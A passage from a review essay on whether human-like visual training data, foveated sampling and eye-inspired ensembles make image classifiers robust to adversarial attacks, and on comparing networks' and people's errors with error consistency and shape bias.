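FGSM is a weak attack, especially with such large single steps, and some CIFAR-10 networks became more accurate again at the highest budgets. The researchers say they did not need a stronger attack because they were not proposing a defence, but Carlini and colleagues' warning about weak attacks also applies to comparisons between datasets. A stronger attack such as PGD could change the size of the differences, but the gap between digits and objects would probably remain because it is large and appears in all three designs.

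The experiment supports the premise that training data affects robustness, but not the idea that human-like data improves it. Networks trained on white digits on a black background were more robust than those trained on photographs of ships and dogs, even though the digits are much less like a child's surroundings. This is probably because digits have simple, high-contrast shapes that a small perturbation cannot easily hide.

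*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on data and adversarial robustness, covers properties such as the number of samples, their dimensionality, the separation between classes and the quality of labels. Training on a child's visual experience would change several of these at once, and some changes might improve robustness while others reduce it. Repeated views of the same toys provide many samples of each object, but cluttered rooms vary in more ways than centred photographs do, so a network may need more samples to learn from them robustly.

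## Experiments that sample images as the eye does

Each photograph in all these experiments is uniformly sharp or uniformly blurred, but people never see a scene that way. According to *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, by Muhammad Shah and Bhiksha Raj, an adult sees less than 1% of the visual field in full detail, and sharpness and colour fall off steeply with distance from the point of gaze. Researchers call this foveation, after the fovea, the small pit in the retina where the colour receptors are packed most closely.

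The eye also jumps to a new point several times a second, and between jumps it makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives their size as 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The eye can make out details of about 1 arcminute at best, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by more than the finest detail it can see. Someone who looks at a cat for a few seconds therefore sees many versions of it, some sharp and some blurred and pale. This variety might keep human vision from relying on the fine patterns that attackers exploit.

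### Changing the images or changing the network

Foveating only the training photographs changes the data, as the developmental visual diet does. If the sampling is built into the network, it becomes part of the model and also filters every test picture. Any gain in robustness may then come from that filter, so it is not evidence that better training data makes networks robust.

The main comparisons in this area keep the sampling in place at test time, so they mix the effect of training on foveated images with the effect of foveating the test images. Training networks with and without foveation, and testing each with and without it, would separate the two effects. A network trained only on foveated images may do badly on uniformly sharp ones just because they are unfamiliar, so the comparison should use the share of correct answers each network keeps under attack.

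Some recent work changes only the network, not the training images. *FOVI* (2026) fits a foveated input stage to existing vision models, mainly to save computation. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) modifies a self-attention network so that it combines information at several scales and fully processes only some patches of the picture. With a target of fully processing half the patches, its average accuracy under attack was 33.3%, against 26.3% for the standard network. Both networks trained on the same 100 ImageNet categories, so the images can't explain the difference. The network also resembles the eye only loosely. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it uses the same mix of scales for every part of the picture, with no blurry periphery, and picks all its "fixations" at once.

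### Retina-like sampling

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) tested two features of primate vision separately. Its "retinal" network resamples each picture densely around a fixation point and sparsely farther out, which magnifies the centre and squeezes the edges.

Their "cortical" network imitates the range of receptive field sizes in the visual cortex. It takes four square crops around the fixation point, between 40 and 240 pixels wide, and resizes each to 40 by 40 pixels. The smallest crop shows a little of the scene in full detail, and the largest shows most of it coarsely. Each crop goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches' outputs.

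During training, the fixation point was random. At test time, both networks averaged their outputs over five preset fixation points, four toward the corners and one in the middle. Averaging can help by itself, so Vuyyuru and colleagues also tested an ordinary network that averaged over five regions of the image.

They attacked the networks mainly with five-step PGD under the L-infinity measure, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They also tried L1 and L2 budgets, FGSM and longer attacks. At budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the two mechanisms raised accuracy by 0 to about 30 percentage points over the better ordinary network. This range includes the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, but most of the experiments used only ten visually distinct ImageNet categories, which are harder to confuse than the full thousand. The mechanisms gave little or no benefit at larger budgets, and on CIFAR-10 both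 networks remained less robust than an adversarially trained one.

Retinal sampling did not reduce clean accuracy. On the full ImageNet, the network that used it scored 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for the network that averaged over five regions and 59.5% for the standard one. The cortical network scored 56.3%.

Vuyyuru and colleagues then removed parts of each mechanism. Shrinking and enlarging the picture uniformly made the network less robust than the baseline, so the benefit of retinal sampling seems to come from its unevenness. For the cortical network, splitting the computation between branches did not help by itself. Blurring helped slightly, and using only the coarsest crop helped more, but less than using all four scales together. The researchers speculate that uneven sampling pushes a network to learn larger features, which are harder to disturb. That would be an effect of the training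 images, but they did not test which features the networks learned.

### Checking for hidden gradients

A sampling step at the front of a network could simply make its gradients less useful to an attacker. Vuyyuru and colleagues passed the gradient through the whole sampling step and ran several checks:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow very large perturbations | Accuracy stays above zero | It fell to 0% at a budget of 0.5 |
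| Compare PGD with one-step FGSM | FGSM does more damage | PGD did at least as much |
| Compare PGD with attacks that lack the exact gradient | They do more damage | PGD did more |
| Run PGD for up to 1,000 steps | Accuracy keeps falling | It changed little |

These are sensible checks, and the attacker did not have to deal with randomness because the fixation points were fixed at test time. The checks make a serious gradient problem less likely, but they don't guarantee that the attack found every weakness.

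Shah and Raj later tested their own version of the retinal sampling against a stronger, automatic form of PGD. They compared it with R-Blur, which adds random noise to a picture, then blurs it and removes more of its colour the farther a point is from the fixation point. Both methods averaged over five fixation points chosen by a model that predicts where people look. The table gives average accuracy over the attack budgets they used.

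| Network | Clean Ecoset | Ecoset under attack | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, averaged over five altered copies | 67.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Retina-like sampling | 71.1% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| R-Blur | 63.3% | 23.8% | 17.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.1% | 47.5% | 43.5% |

Retina-like sampling hardly did better than averaging over five slightly rotated, shifted or slanted copies of each image. This suggests that the large gains with ten categories do not carry over to harder problems, although the networks, categories and attacks all differed from those of Vuyyuru and colleagues.

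R-Blur did much better, though much of its advantage came from noise. When Shah and Raj removed its parts one at a time, robustness fell most without the noise during training and second most without the uneven blur. Blurring the whole image evenly helped only very slightly. Random noise gave almost no protection in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, but their noise was no larger than the attack. Shah and Raj trained the networks in their certification tests with noise of standard deviation 0.125, about 16 times the largest L-infinity budget in their experiments.

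Those tests give some evidence that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The method runs a network on up to 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and uses statistics to find a distance within which altering the picture almost certainly cannot change the most common answer. R-Blur networks trained without noise still had more than half the certified accuracy of those trained with it, so the blur and loss of colour seem to provide some real protection. However, the guarantee applies only to the most common answer across the noisy copies, not to the answer the network gives when run once on the original picture.

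### Robust networks and peripheral vision

Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether adversarial training, which uses ordinary photographs and has no model of the eye, leads a network to discard the same information as human peripheral vision does.

Each "robust" image began as random noise and was adjusted until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 responded to it almost as it did to a particular photograph. The remaining differences between the image and the photograph show what the network ignores, because they hardly affect that layer. Robust images look like scrambled versions of the original photograph, while images made in the same way from an ordinary ResNet-50 look nothing like it.

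For comparison, they made "texforms" with a model of peripheral vision. A texform keeps the coarse layout of a picture and the statistics of its local textures, such as how rough or stripy each region is, but not the exact position of each detail.

Twelve people did two tasks while looking at the centre of a screen. In one, they saw three images briefly in the periphery, one after another, and picked the odd one out (chance accuracy 33.3%). In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it (chance accuracy 50%). Harrington and Deza varied the eccentricity, the angle between the point of gaze and the image.

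People could tell the ordinary network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance from the center of gaze. With the robust images and the texforms, they got worse as the distance increased, and the decline was similar for both. Slightly beyond 30 degrees, they could hardly tell the robust images from the originals.

This supports the idea that adversarially trained networks and peripheral vision discard some of the same detail. But Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings to match the distortion in the robust images, which makes similar curves less surprising. The ordinary network's images were also so unlike the originals that the difference was hard to miss. A stricter control would use another kind of distortion that is equally visible at the centre of gaze. If people also stopped noticing that distortion farther out, the result would reflect the weakness of peripheral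 vision more than a special resemblance to robust networks.

Even a close resemblance would not establish that peripheral vision makes people robust. The tasks measured whether people could tell images apart, not whether they could name the object, and they did not include adversarial attacks on the participants' vision. Harrington and Deza conjecture that peripheral vision does contribute to robustness. A child who looks around a room sees the same cup both sharply and in scrambled form, and may learn to treat the two as the same thing. They connect this idea to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which an ordinary network became more robust after training on "robust" images. In MIT CSAIL's *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines*, Thomas Wallis, a perception researcher who was not involved in the work, calls the idea an "intriguing hypothesis" worth investigating further.

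A direct test of the conjecture would be to train a network on both texforms and ordinary photographs, then attack it on ordinary photographs. Shah and Raj cite a related 2021 study by Gant, Banburski and Deza, which trained networks on images with altered peripheral texture and reported 40% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.005. The attack used only five steps of PGD, so a stronger one might lower that figure.

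### An ensemble inspired by eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed much more for a design inspired by the eye. They suspect that networks are vulnerable partly because they are trained on still, sharp pictures with labels, while people recognise things from a long stream of changing views. Their network therefore receives several views of each picture at once. It copies a 32 by 32 picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise, and slightly changes the copies' position, contrast and colour. It then resizes the copies to a common size and stacks them into one input.

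The other part of the defence, which has little to do with the eye, combines the answers of simple classifiers, each trained on a different layer of the network. The rule for combining them, called CrossMax, limits the influence of any one layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this approach after noticing that an attack on a network's final answer often leaves its earlier layers responding as they did to the original picture.

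Suppose two layers favour "dog" over "cat" by 2 points each, and an attack makes a third favour "cat" by 10. An ordinary average favours "cat" by 2 points. CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that its top class scores zero, then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is zero. "Dog" then has scores of 0, 0 and −10, and "cat" has −2, −2 and 0. Taking the middle score for each class gives 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so CrossMax correctly chooses "dog". In the full system, CrossMax takes the third-highest score across the layers instead of the middle one.

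Without adversarial training, the best version scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, under AutoAttack at 8/255. With light adversarial training, the scores rose to about 78% and 51%, above the top entries in the public rankings. The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so their margin of error is roughly 8 points either way. With the multi-resolution input alone, the network scored 41%, and combining layers and several trained networks provided the rest.

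Another reason for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's confidence was that attacks on their network often produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

### The score under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. AutoAttack gave results close to those in the code's documentation, but attacks adapted to the defence were far more effective.

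| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with the randomness averaged out | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Strongest combination | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence hid its gradients in two ways. Its random noise and shifts made the loss vary erratically, so a single gradient was unreliable for choosing the attack's next step. CrossMax also obscured the gradients, probably because it selects one score for each class and reveals little about the others. An attack that simply averaged the layers' scores found adversarial examples that also worked against the real defence.

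A separate check could have shown, before anyone designed a new attack, that the original attack was too weak to support a claim of high robustness. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found only 60% of these examples.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack also had an error. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. After 20 rounds, the total change could in principle reach 160/255. Fort (2025) reported the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the researchers acknowledged and corrected it. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

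Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger network that used all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues tested the smaller network that the public code produces, so the two figures are consistent. Both are well below the original 48% but well above the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network. This suggests that the defence provides some protection, though the tests do not separate the effect of the eye-inspired input from that of the ensemble.

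Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most people chose the same answers as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in a more careful study of CIFAR-10. Fort's two pictures were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is with the defence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes made sense to people.

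### Testing biologically inspired defences

Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision can help build intuition for a defence but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". Interpretable perturbations are not a trustworthy signal either. Adversarially trained networks often produce them, but this defence and an earlier one called ME-Net also did, and both turned out to have low robustness.

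Features borrowed from the eye can make robustness harder to test. Random movements and noisy receptors make the gradient unreliable, and a discrete choice about where to look can block it. The network of Akkaya and colleagues makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to process each patch, and its accuracy under attack rises to 45.9% when the target is to process a fifth of the patches. Processing fewer patches may give the attacker less to exploit, or it may leave fewer paths for the gradient through the network. An attack that replaces the yes-or-no decision with a smooth approximation would help distinguish these explanations.

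The developmental visual diet avoids these difficulties because it changes only the training images, although Lu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack on it. Researchers testing it should still confirm that their attack can find adversarial examples known to exist. They should also save the altered images and compare them with the originals in a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues did after correcting their mistake.

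## Whether the networks make the mistakes people make

A network can resemble people in its accuracy, in how fast that accuracy falls as the images get worse, or in which images it gets wrong. Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80% of sharp photographs and 50% of blurred ones. They match on the first two measures but might still fail on different photographs, for example if the person misses small objects and the network misses objects in unusual colours.

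Studies of visual diet often compare networks with people only on accuracy or how it declines. For instance, networks trained on the developmental visual diet resemble people in how their accuracy falls as blur increases.

### Measuring agreement on individual images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare individual errors. Suppose observers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on a share $p_i p_j$ of the images and both be wrong on a share $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$. These two shares add up to the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$. Error consistency, written $\kappa$ (kappa), compares it with the agreement that the experimenter observes, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

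$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

If a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 80, they would be expected to agree on 74 by chance, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 2. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74)/0.26, or about 0.23. The network then misses five of the ten pictures the person misses, compared with the two expected by chance.

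Kappa does not depend on which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and the network mistakes the same bear for a truck, the picture still counts as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two observers use the same strategy.

A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. Even if the network in the example misclassified all ten pictures that the person did, it would also misclassify ten that the person got right, and kappa would be only 0.62. If one observer is always right or always wrong, kappa is zero however well the other does.

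Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some of the images and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa is the share of images on which the result is copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa depends on both that share and the difference in accuracy, unless the copied observer is right on exactly half the images.

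Klein and colleagues also show how uncertain kappa is. They randomly draw as many images as the original experiment had from its results, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and use the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. With 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

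### Early comparisons with people

Before anyone applied error consistency to networks, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how accurately people and three ImageNet networks classified pictures, and how much their accuracy declined under twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback in the brain, and chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "chair".

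People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better with low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, the networks increasingly chose a few of the 16 categories, while people continued to use all of them about equally.

Networks trained on a distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did, but the skill transferred poorly to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, scored at chance on pictures with uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues note that people can recognise objects through a shower of confetti even if they have never seen one before. Seeing many kinds of distortion would therefore explain human robustness only if it taught people something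 that carries over to new kinds.

In the 2018 experiment, different people saw different pictures, so nobody could use its data to compare errors image by image. *Beyond accuracy* made that comparison with other data, including 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, each combining one object's shape with another's texture. An answer counted as correct if it named the shape.

| Pair of observers | Kappa on cue-conflict pictures |
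|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its designers meant it to resemble the primate visual system, but its errors were almost the same as ResNet-50's and no closer to people's. Among sixteen standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors that were more like people's on silhouettes, less like people's on ordinary photographs, and no more like people's on cue-conflict pictures or edge drawings.

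Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The conclusion is reasonable, but kappa supports it less than the table suggests. On average, people named the shape in about 78% of the cue-conflict pictures and ResNet-50 in 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa could be at most about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half the maximum. On edge drawings, where the accuracies were about 87% and 14%, the maximum was only about 0.05. The accuracies alone showed that the networks did not rely on shape as people do.

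### What larger training sets changed

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. The human data came from 90 people and 85,120 trials, with several people seeing the same pictures. The table shows average accuracy and average error consistency with people for some of the networks.

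| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Second ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (L2 budget 3) | 1.3 million | 53.0% | 0.239 |

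More accurate networks don't necessarily make more human-like errors. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate network and beat people overall, yet its kappa was lower than that of either ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, had the most human-like errors of all 52 networks.

CLIP and the other networks with large training sets are the main challenge to the idea that networks fall short because they lack human-like visual experience. CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, which don't reproduce a child's developing eyesight, first-person view or continuous experience over time. Networks can therefore make progress toward human-like errors without childlike training data.

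The amount of data does not fully explain CLIP's result, since Noisy Student learned from a comparable number of images. Better labels don't seem to explain it either. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought little improvement. CLIP's training method also worked poorly with a ResNet-50, and they suggest that it helps only with the right network design.

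They found that learning without labels usually made little difference to accuracy on distorted pictures. Networks trained with SimCLR, the self-supervised method that Cai and colleagues later used, were an exception and coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. But networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images had the same random crops, colour changes and blur. SimCLR's advantage therefore came from the altered images rather than the learning objective, which is encouraging for research on visual diet.

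Adversarial training, which makes networks less vulnerable to attack, also made their errors more human-like. In a series of otherwise similar ResNet-50s, kappa rose from 0.178 without adversarial training to 0.240 with the largest training budget. Shape bias rose too, but accuracy on distorted pictures fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

Averaging over all 17 sets also obscures two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, where people did better than the networks, the errors of more accurate networks were more like people's. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks did better than people, more accurate networks showed no such improvement. The limit on kappa may explain part of this difference, because the highest possible kappa rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people and falls once the network overtakes them.

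When Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. That gap may be somewhat inflated, because two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a network do. Many differences between networks were within the uncertainty, and every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The two ordinary ResNet-50s in the table differ by 0.030, which is another reason not to read much into small gains.

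### Recent models

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) used the same benchmark to test ViT-22B, a self-attention network with 22 billion weights and an even larger training set of about four billion images. The paper reports results for versions that differed in the resolution of the images used for their final training. One version had a shape bias of 87%, a record at the time, another had the highest error consistency on the benchmark, and a third was the most accurate on distorted images. Which version is most human-like therefore depends on the measure.

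The developmental diet reached a shape bias of 0.90 with a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.5 million images of Ecoset. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the test procedures differed, but the diet produced a similar preference for shape with less than a thousandth of the images. A preference for shape does not guarantee an equal gain in error consistency. If the diet did bring such a gain, it would produce human-like errors with far fewer images than scaling requires.

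*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures or describe them, and found no clear link between their shape bias and the size of their language model. OpenAI's GPT-4V, released in 2023, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study.

More recent measurements still show a gap between models and people in individual errors. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses distorted pictures designed to challenge models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Its test images differ from those in the 2021 study, so the higher top score does not show that models have become more human-like since then.

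### Shape bias and human-like errors

If relying on shape makes a network's errors more human-like, training data that raises shape bias should also raise kappa. Geirhos and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-50s trained with different amounts of painting-style pictures. On cue-conflict pictures, kappa rose from 0.068 at a shape bias of 21.4% to 0.098 at 34.7% and 0.195 at 81.4%.

This relationship is partly a result of how the test is designed. A network that identifies more shapes gets more of the cue-conflict pictures right, which brings its accuracy closer to people's and raises the highest kappa it can reach. The final score of 0.195 is above 0.12, the highest kappa the ordinary ResNet-50 could have reached with its accuracy.

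A network can gain shape bias without making more human-like errors. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), further training on altered images raised a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors significantly less like people's. A self-attention network also gained shape bias, but the consistency of its errors with people's did not change significantly. The high shape bias produced by the developmental diet therefore does not show whether a network makes the same individual errors as people.

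Training images can nevertheless have a large effect on which errors a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues compared two networks of different designs, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. On edge drawings, the kappa between them was 0.68. The kappa was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on painting-style pictures. On silhouettes, the kappas for the two pairs were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67.

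Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. This supports the premise of the visual diet argument, though differences in accuracy may have lowered some of the scores between the two ResNet-50s. It does not show which training images would make a network's errors more like people's.

### How early children become robust

If people became robust mainly by seeing more images, young children should be much worse than adults at recognizing distorted images. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults.

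To keep the children interested, the researchers presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. Each child saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and pointed to one of 16 icons. One group saw pictures with up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white. Another saw pictures with eidolon distortions, which displace details by increasing amounts, and a third saw cue-conflict pictures.

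Accuracy improved with age, most between the 4-to-6 and 7-to-9 age groups. But much of the youngest group's disadvantage was already present on undistorted pictures. Relative to their accuracy on those pictures, their accuracy fell about as fast as adults' did with noise, and the match was almost as close with eidolon distortions.

The youngest children's difficulties were also concentrated in certain categories. They recognised aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did, but got only 36% of undamaged clocks right, compared with 97% for adults. This suggests that they had not yet learned some categories but could already recognise others robustly. Shape bias was high at every age, between about 0.88 and 0.97.

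Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a person has seen. They counted fixations, the pauses between eye movements when the eye takes in most of its information. Children aged 4 to 6 make about 2.56 fixations a second. Successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene, so they also tried counting only one new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute. The following rough figures for a five-year-old assume an average of 12 waking hours a day.

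| When to count a new image | Images seen by age five |
|---|---|
| Every minute | 1.3 million |
| Every eight seconds | 10 million |
| Every second | 79 million |
| Every fixation | 202 million |

The lowest figure happens to match the number of photographs in ImageNet. But networks process each photograph many times during training, so Huber and colleagues also compared people with the total number of pictures a network had processed. Using the two highest estimates of how many pictures people see, two ImageNet networks had processed about as many as children aged 4 to 6 had seen, but the networks were 15% to 30% less robust. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images, was nearly as robust as 13- to 15-year-olds. Its accuracy on the more heavily damaged pictures was 64.2%, compared with 65.9% for the teenagers. It had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training, about ten times as many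 as the teenagers had seen, even if every fixation is counted as a separate picture.

These comparisons measure accuracy and how it declines. They slightly favour people because the researchers, to avoid frustrating the children, used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The adult scores are also less certain because only three adults took part in each experiment. But the differences in data efficiency that Huber and colleagues found are large enough that neither problem is likely to account for them.

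The children's results are evidence against a simple version of the diet argument, in which people slowly become robust by seeing more rain, darkness and blur, because most of the ability is present by about age five. They do not rule out an effect of early experience, since a four-year-old is long past the months of infancy when vision is blurriest and colours look palest. An inborn visual system could also explain the results. Children might need fewer images than networks do because what they see is continuous, or because they choose where to look.

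### Training on damaged pictures

*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) tested whether training on badly degraded images makes networks more like people. The study used 800 pictures from 16 categories. Each picture began with extreme blur or noise and gradually became clearer, and the researchers recorded how much blur or noise remained when a person first identified the category. Twenty people took part in each condition.

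They then measured the same threshold for AlexNet and VGG-19 networks trained on ordinary pictures, blur, two kinds of noise, or artificial snow, fog and rain. Blur training helped most broadly, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training improved tolerance of noise greatly and of blur modestly. Training on each kind of damaged picture made the networks' thresholds correlate more strongly with people's than training on ordinary pictures did, and noise training gave the strongest correlation.

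This comparison is about how much a picture can be damaged before it is no longer recognized, so it is closest to a comparison of how recognition declines as damage increases. If the correlation was across individual pictures, it also shows that networks and people found the same pictures difficult, but whether it was is unclear from the abstract. Even then, the correlation would not be the same as error consistency, which compares right and wrong answers at a fixed level of damage.

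The results are some evidence against the idea that training should imitate human experience. Children see plenty of rain and very little random pixel noise, yet training on noise brought networks closer to people than training on weather did. Parde and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the noise, since milder noise gave much weaker benefits. Their explanation is compatible with the developmental diet, because infant vision is also strongly degraded, but it suggests that how strong the degradation is may matter more than how natural it is.

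The best evidence that somewhat more human-like training data affects whether a network makes errors on the same images as people comes from VITO, which was trained on selected web video. Its errors were more consistent with people's than an ordinary network's were, but its small lead over the adversarially trained network could easily be due to chance.

### The missing comparison on adversarial images

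None of these comparisons between people and networks trained on human-like visual data used adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues, Veerabadran and colleagues, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images from adversarial attacks, but the networks in those experiments had ordinary or adversarial training. These studies therefore do not show whether training on more human-like data makes a network fail on the same adversarial images as people.

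Attacking a diet-trained network and calculating kappa would not be enough to show whether it makes the mistakes people make. If a white-box attack succeeded on every image, the network would always be wrong and kappa would be zero, however people responded. An attack made for one network would also favour the others in the comparison.

A better test would use a separate group of networks to make adversarial images, then show them to people, an ordinary network and a diet-trained one. The researchers would need to choose a perturbation budget and viewing time at which everyone got roughly three quarters of the images right. Klein and colleagues' advice would require at least 1,000 trials per person, slightly more than anyone completed in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment.

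They should also record which wrong answers people and networks gave, since kappa would count "cat" and "truck" as the same mistake. The test would also need upside-down controls like those of Elsayed and colleagues. If the diet-trained network agreed with people more than the ordinary network did on the adversarial images, and the gap was smaller on the controls, that would be direct evidence that the diet had made its adversarial errors more human-like.

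## Whether the diet changes which features are learned

Lu and colleagues conclude that the developmental visual diet gives networks a "fundamentally different, robust feature set", but a network can become harder to fool without changing its features. Suppose three networks recognise dogs. The first relies on the fine grain of the fur, and changing each pixel by one step out of 255 makes it answer "cat". The second relies on the same grain but classifies with more confidence, so fooling it takes three steps. The third relies on the dog's outline and also takes three steps to fool. The second and third have the same robust accuracy, although only the third uses different features from the first. A picture of a dog's outline filled with cat fur would distinguish the second from the third, because the second would answer "cat" and the third "dog".

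### What cue-conflict images measure

Cue-conflict images work this way, and the painting-style training of Geirhos and colleagues is the clearest case of new images changing which cue a network follows. To check that the painting styles removed texture as a clue, they used BagNets, which only use small patches of a picture and so cannot use a whole outline. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on the painting-style versions, it scored only 10.0%, while a full ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

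The same check would be useful for the developmental diet. If a BagNet did well on images filtered by the early contrast threshold, those images would still contain usable local texture, and the diet-trained network's shape bias would need another explanation.

Shape bias can mislead because it is a ratio. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one ResNet-50 with labels and another to predict how far a picture had been rotated. The second had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for the first. But it named the shape in only slightly more of the cue-conflict pictures, 14.2% against 13.5%. Its shape bias was higher mainly because it named the texture less often, in 29.8% of pictures against 48.2%. Researchers who report shape bias should therefore also report how often a network names the shape and how often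 it names the texture.

A network can also learn features that don't show in its answers. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary ImageNet networks to name the shape in cue-conflict pictures. The probes scored 77.9% using AlexNet's convolutional layers and 66.2% using the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Yet both networks usually answered by texture. Some of the shape information disappeared in the later layers that produce the answer.

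A diet might therefore raise shape bias either by teaching the network new shape features or just by leading its last layers to give more weight to shape features that ordinary training also produces. Training the same kind of probe on a diet-trained network and an ordinary one would help to distinguish these possibilities. If shape were equally easy to read from both networks, the diet would mainly have changed how the network uses its features.

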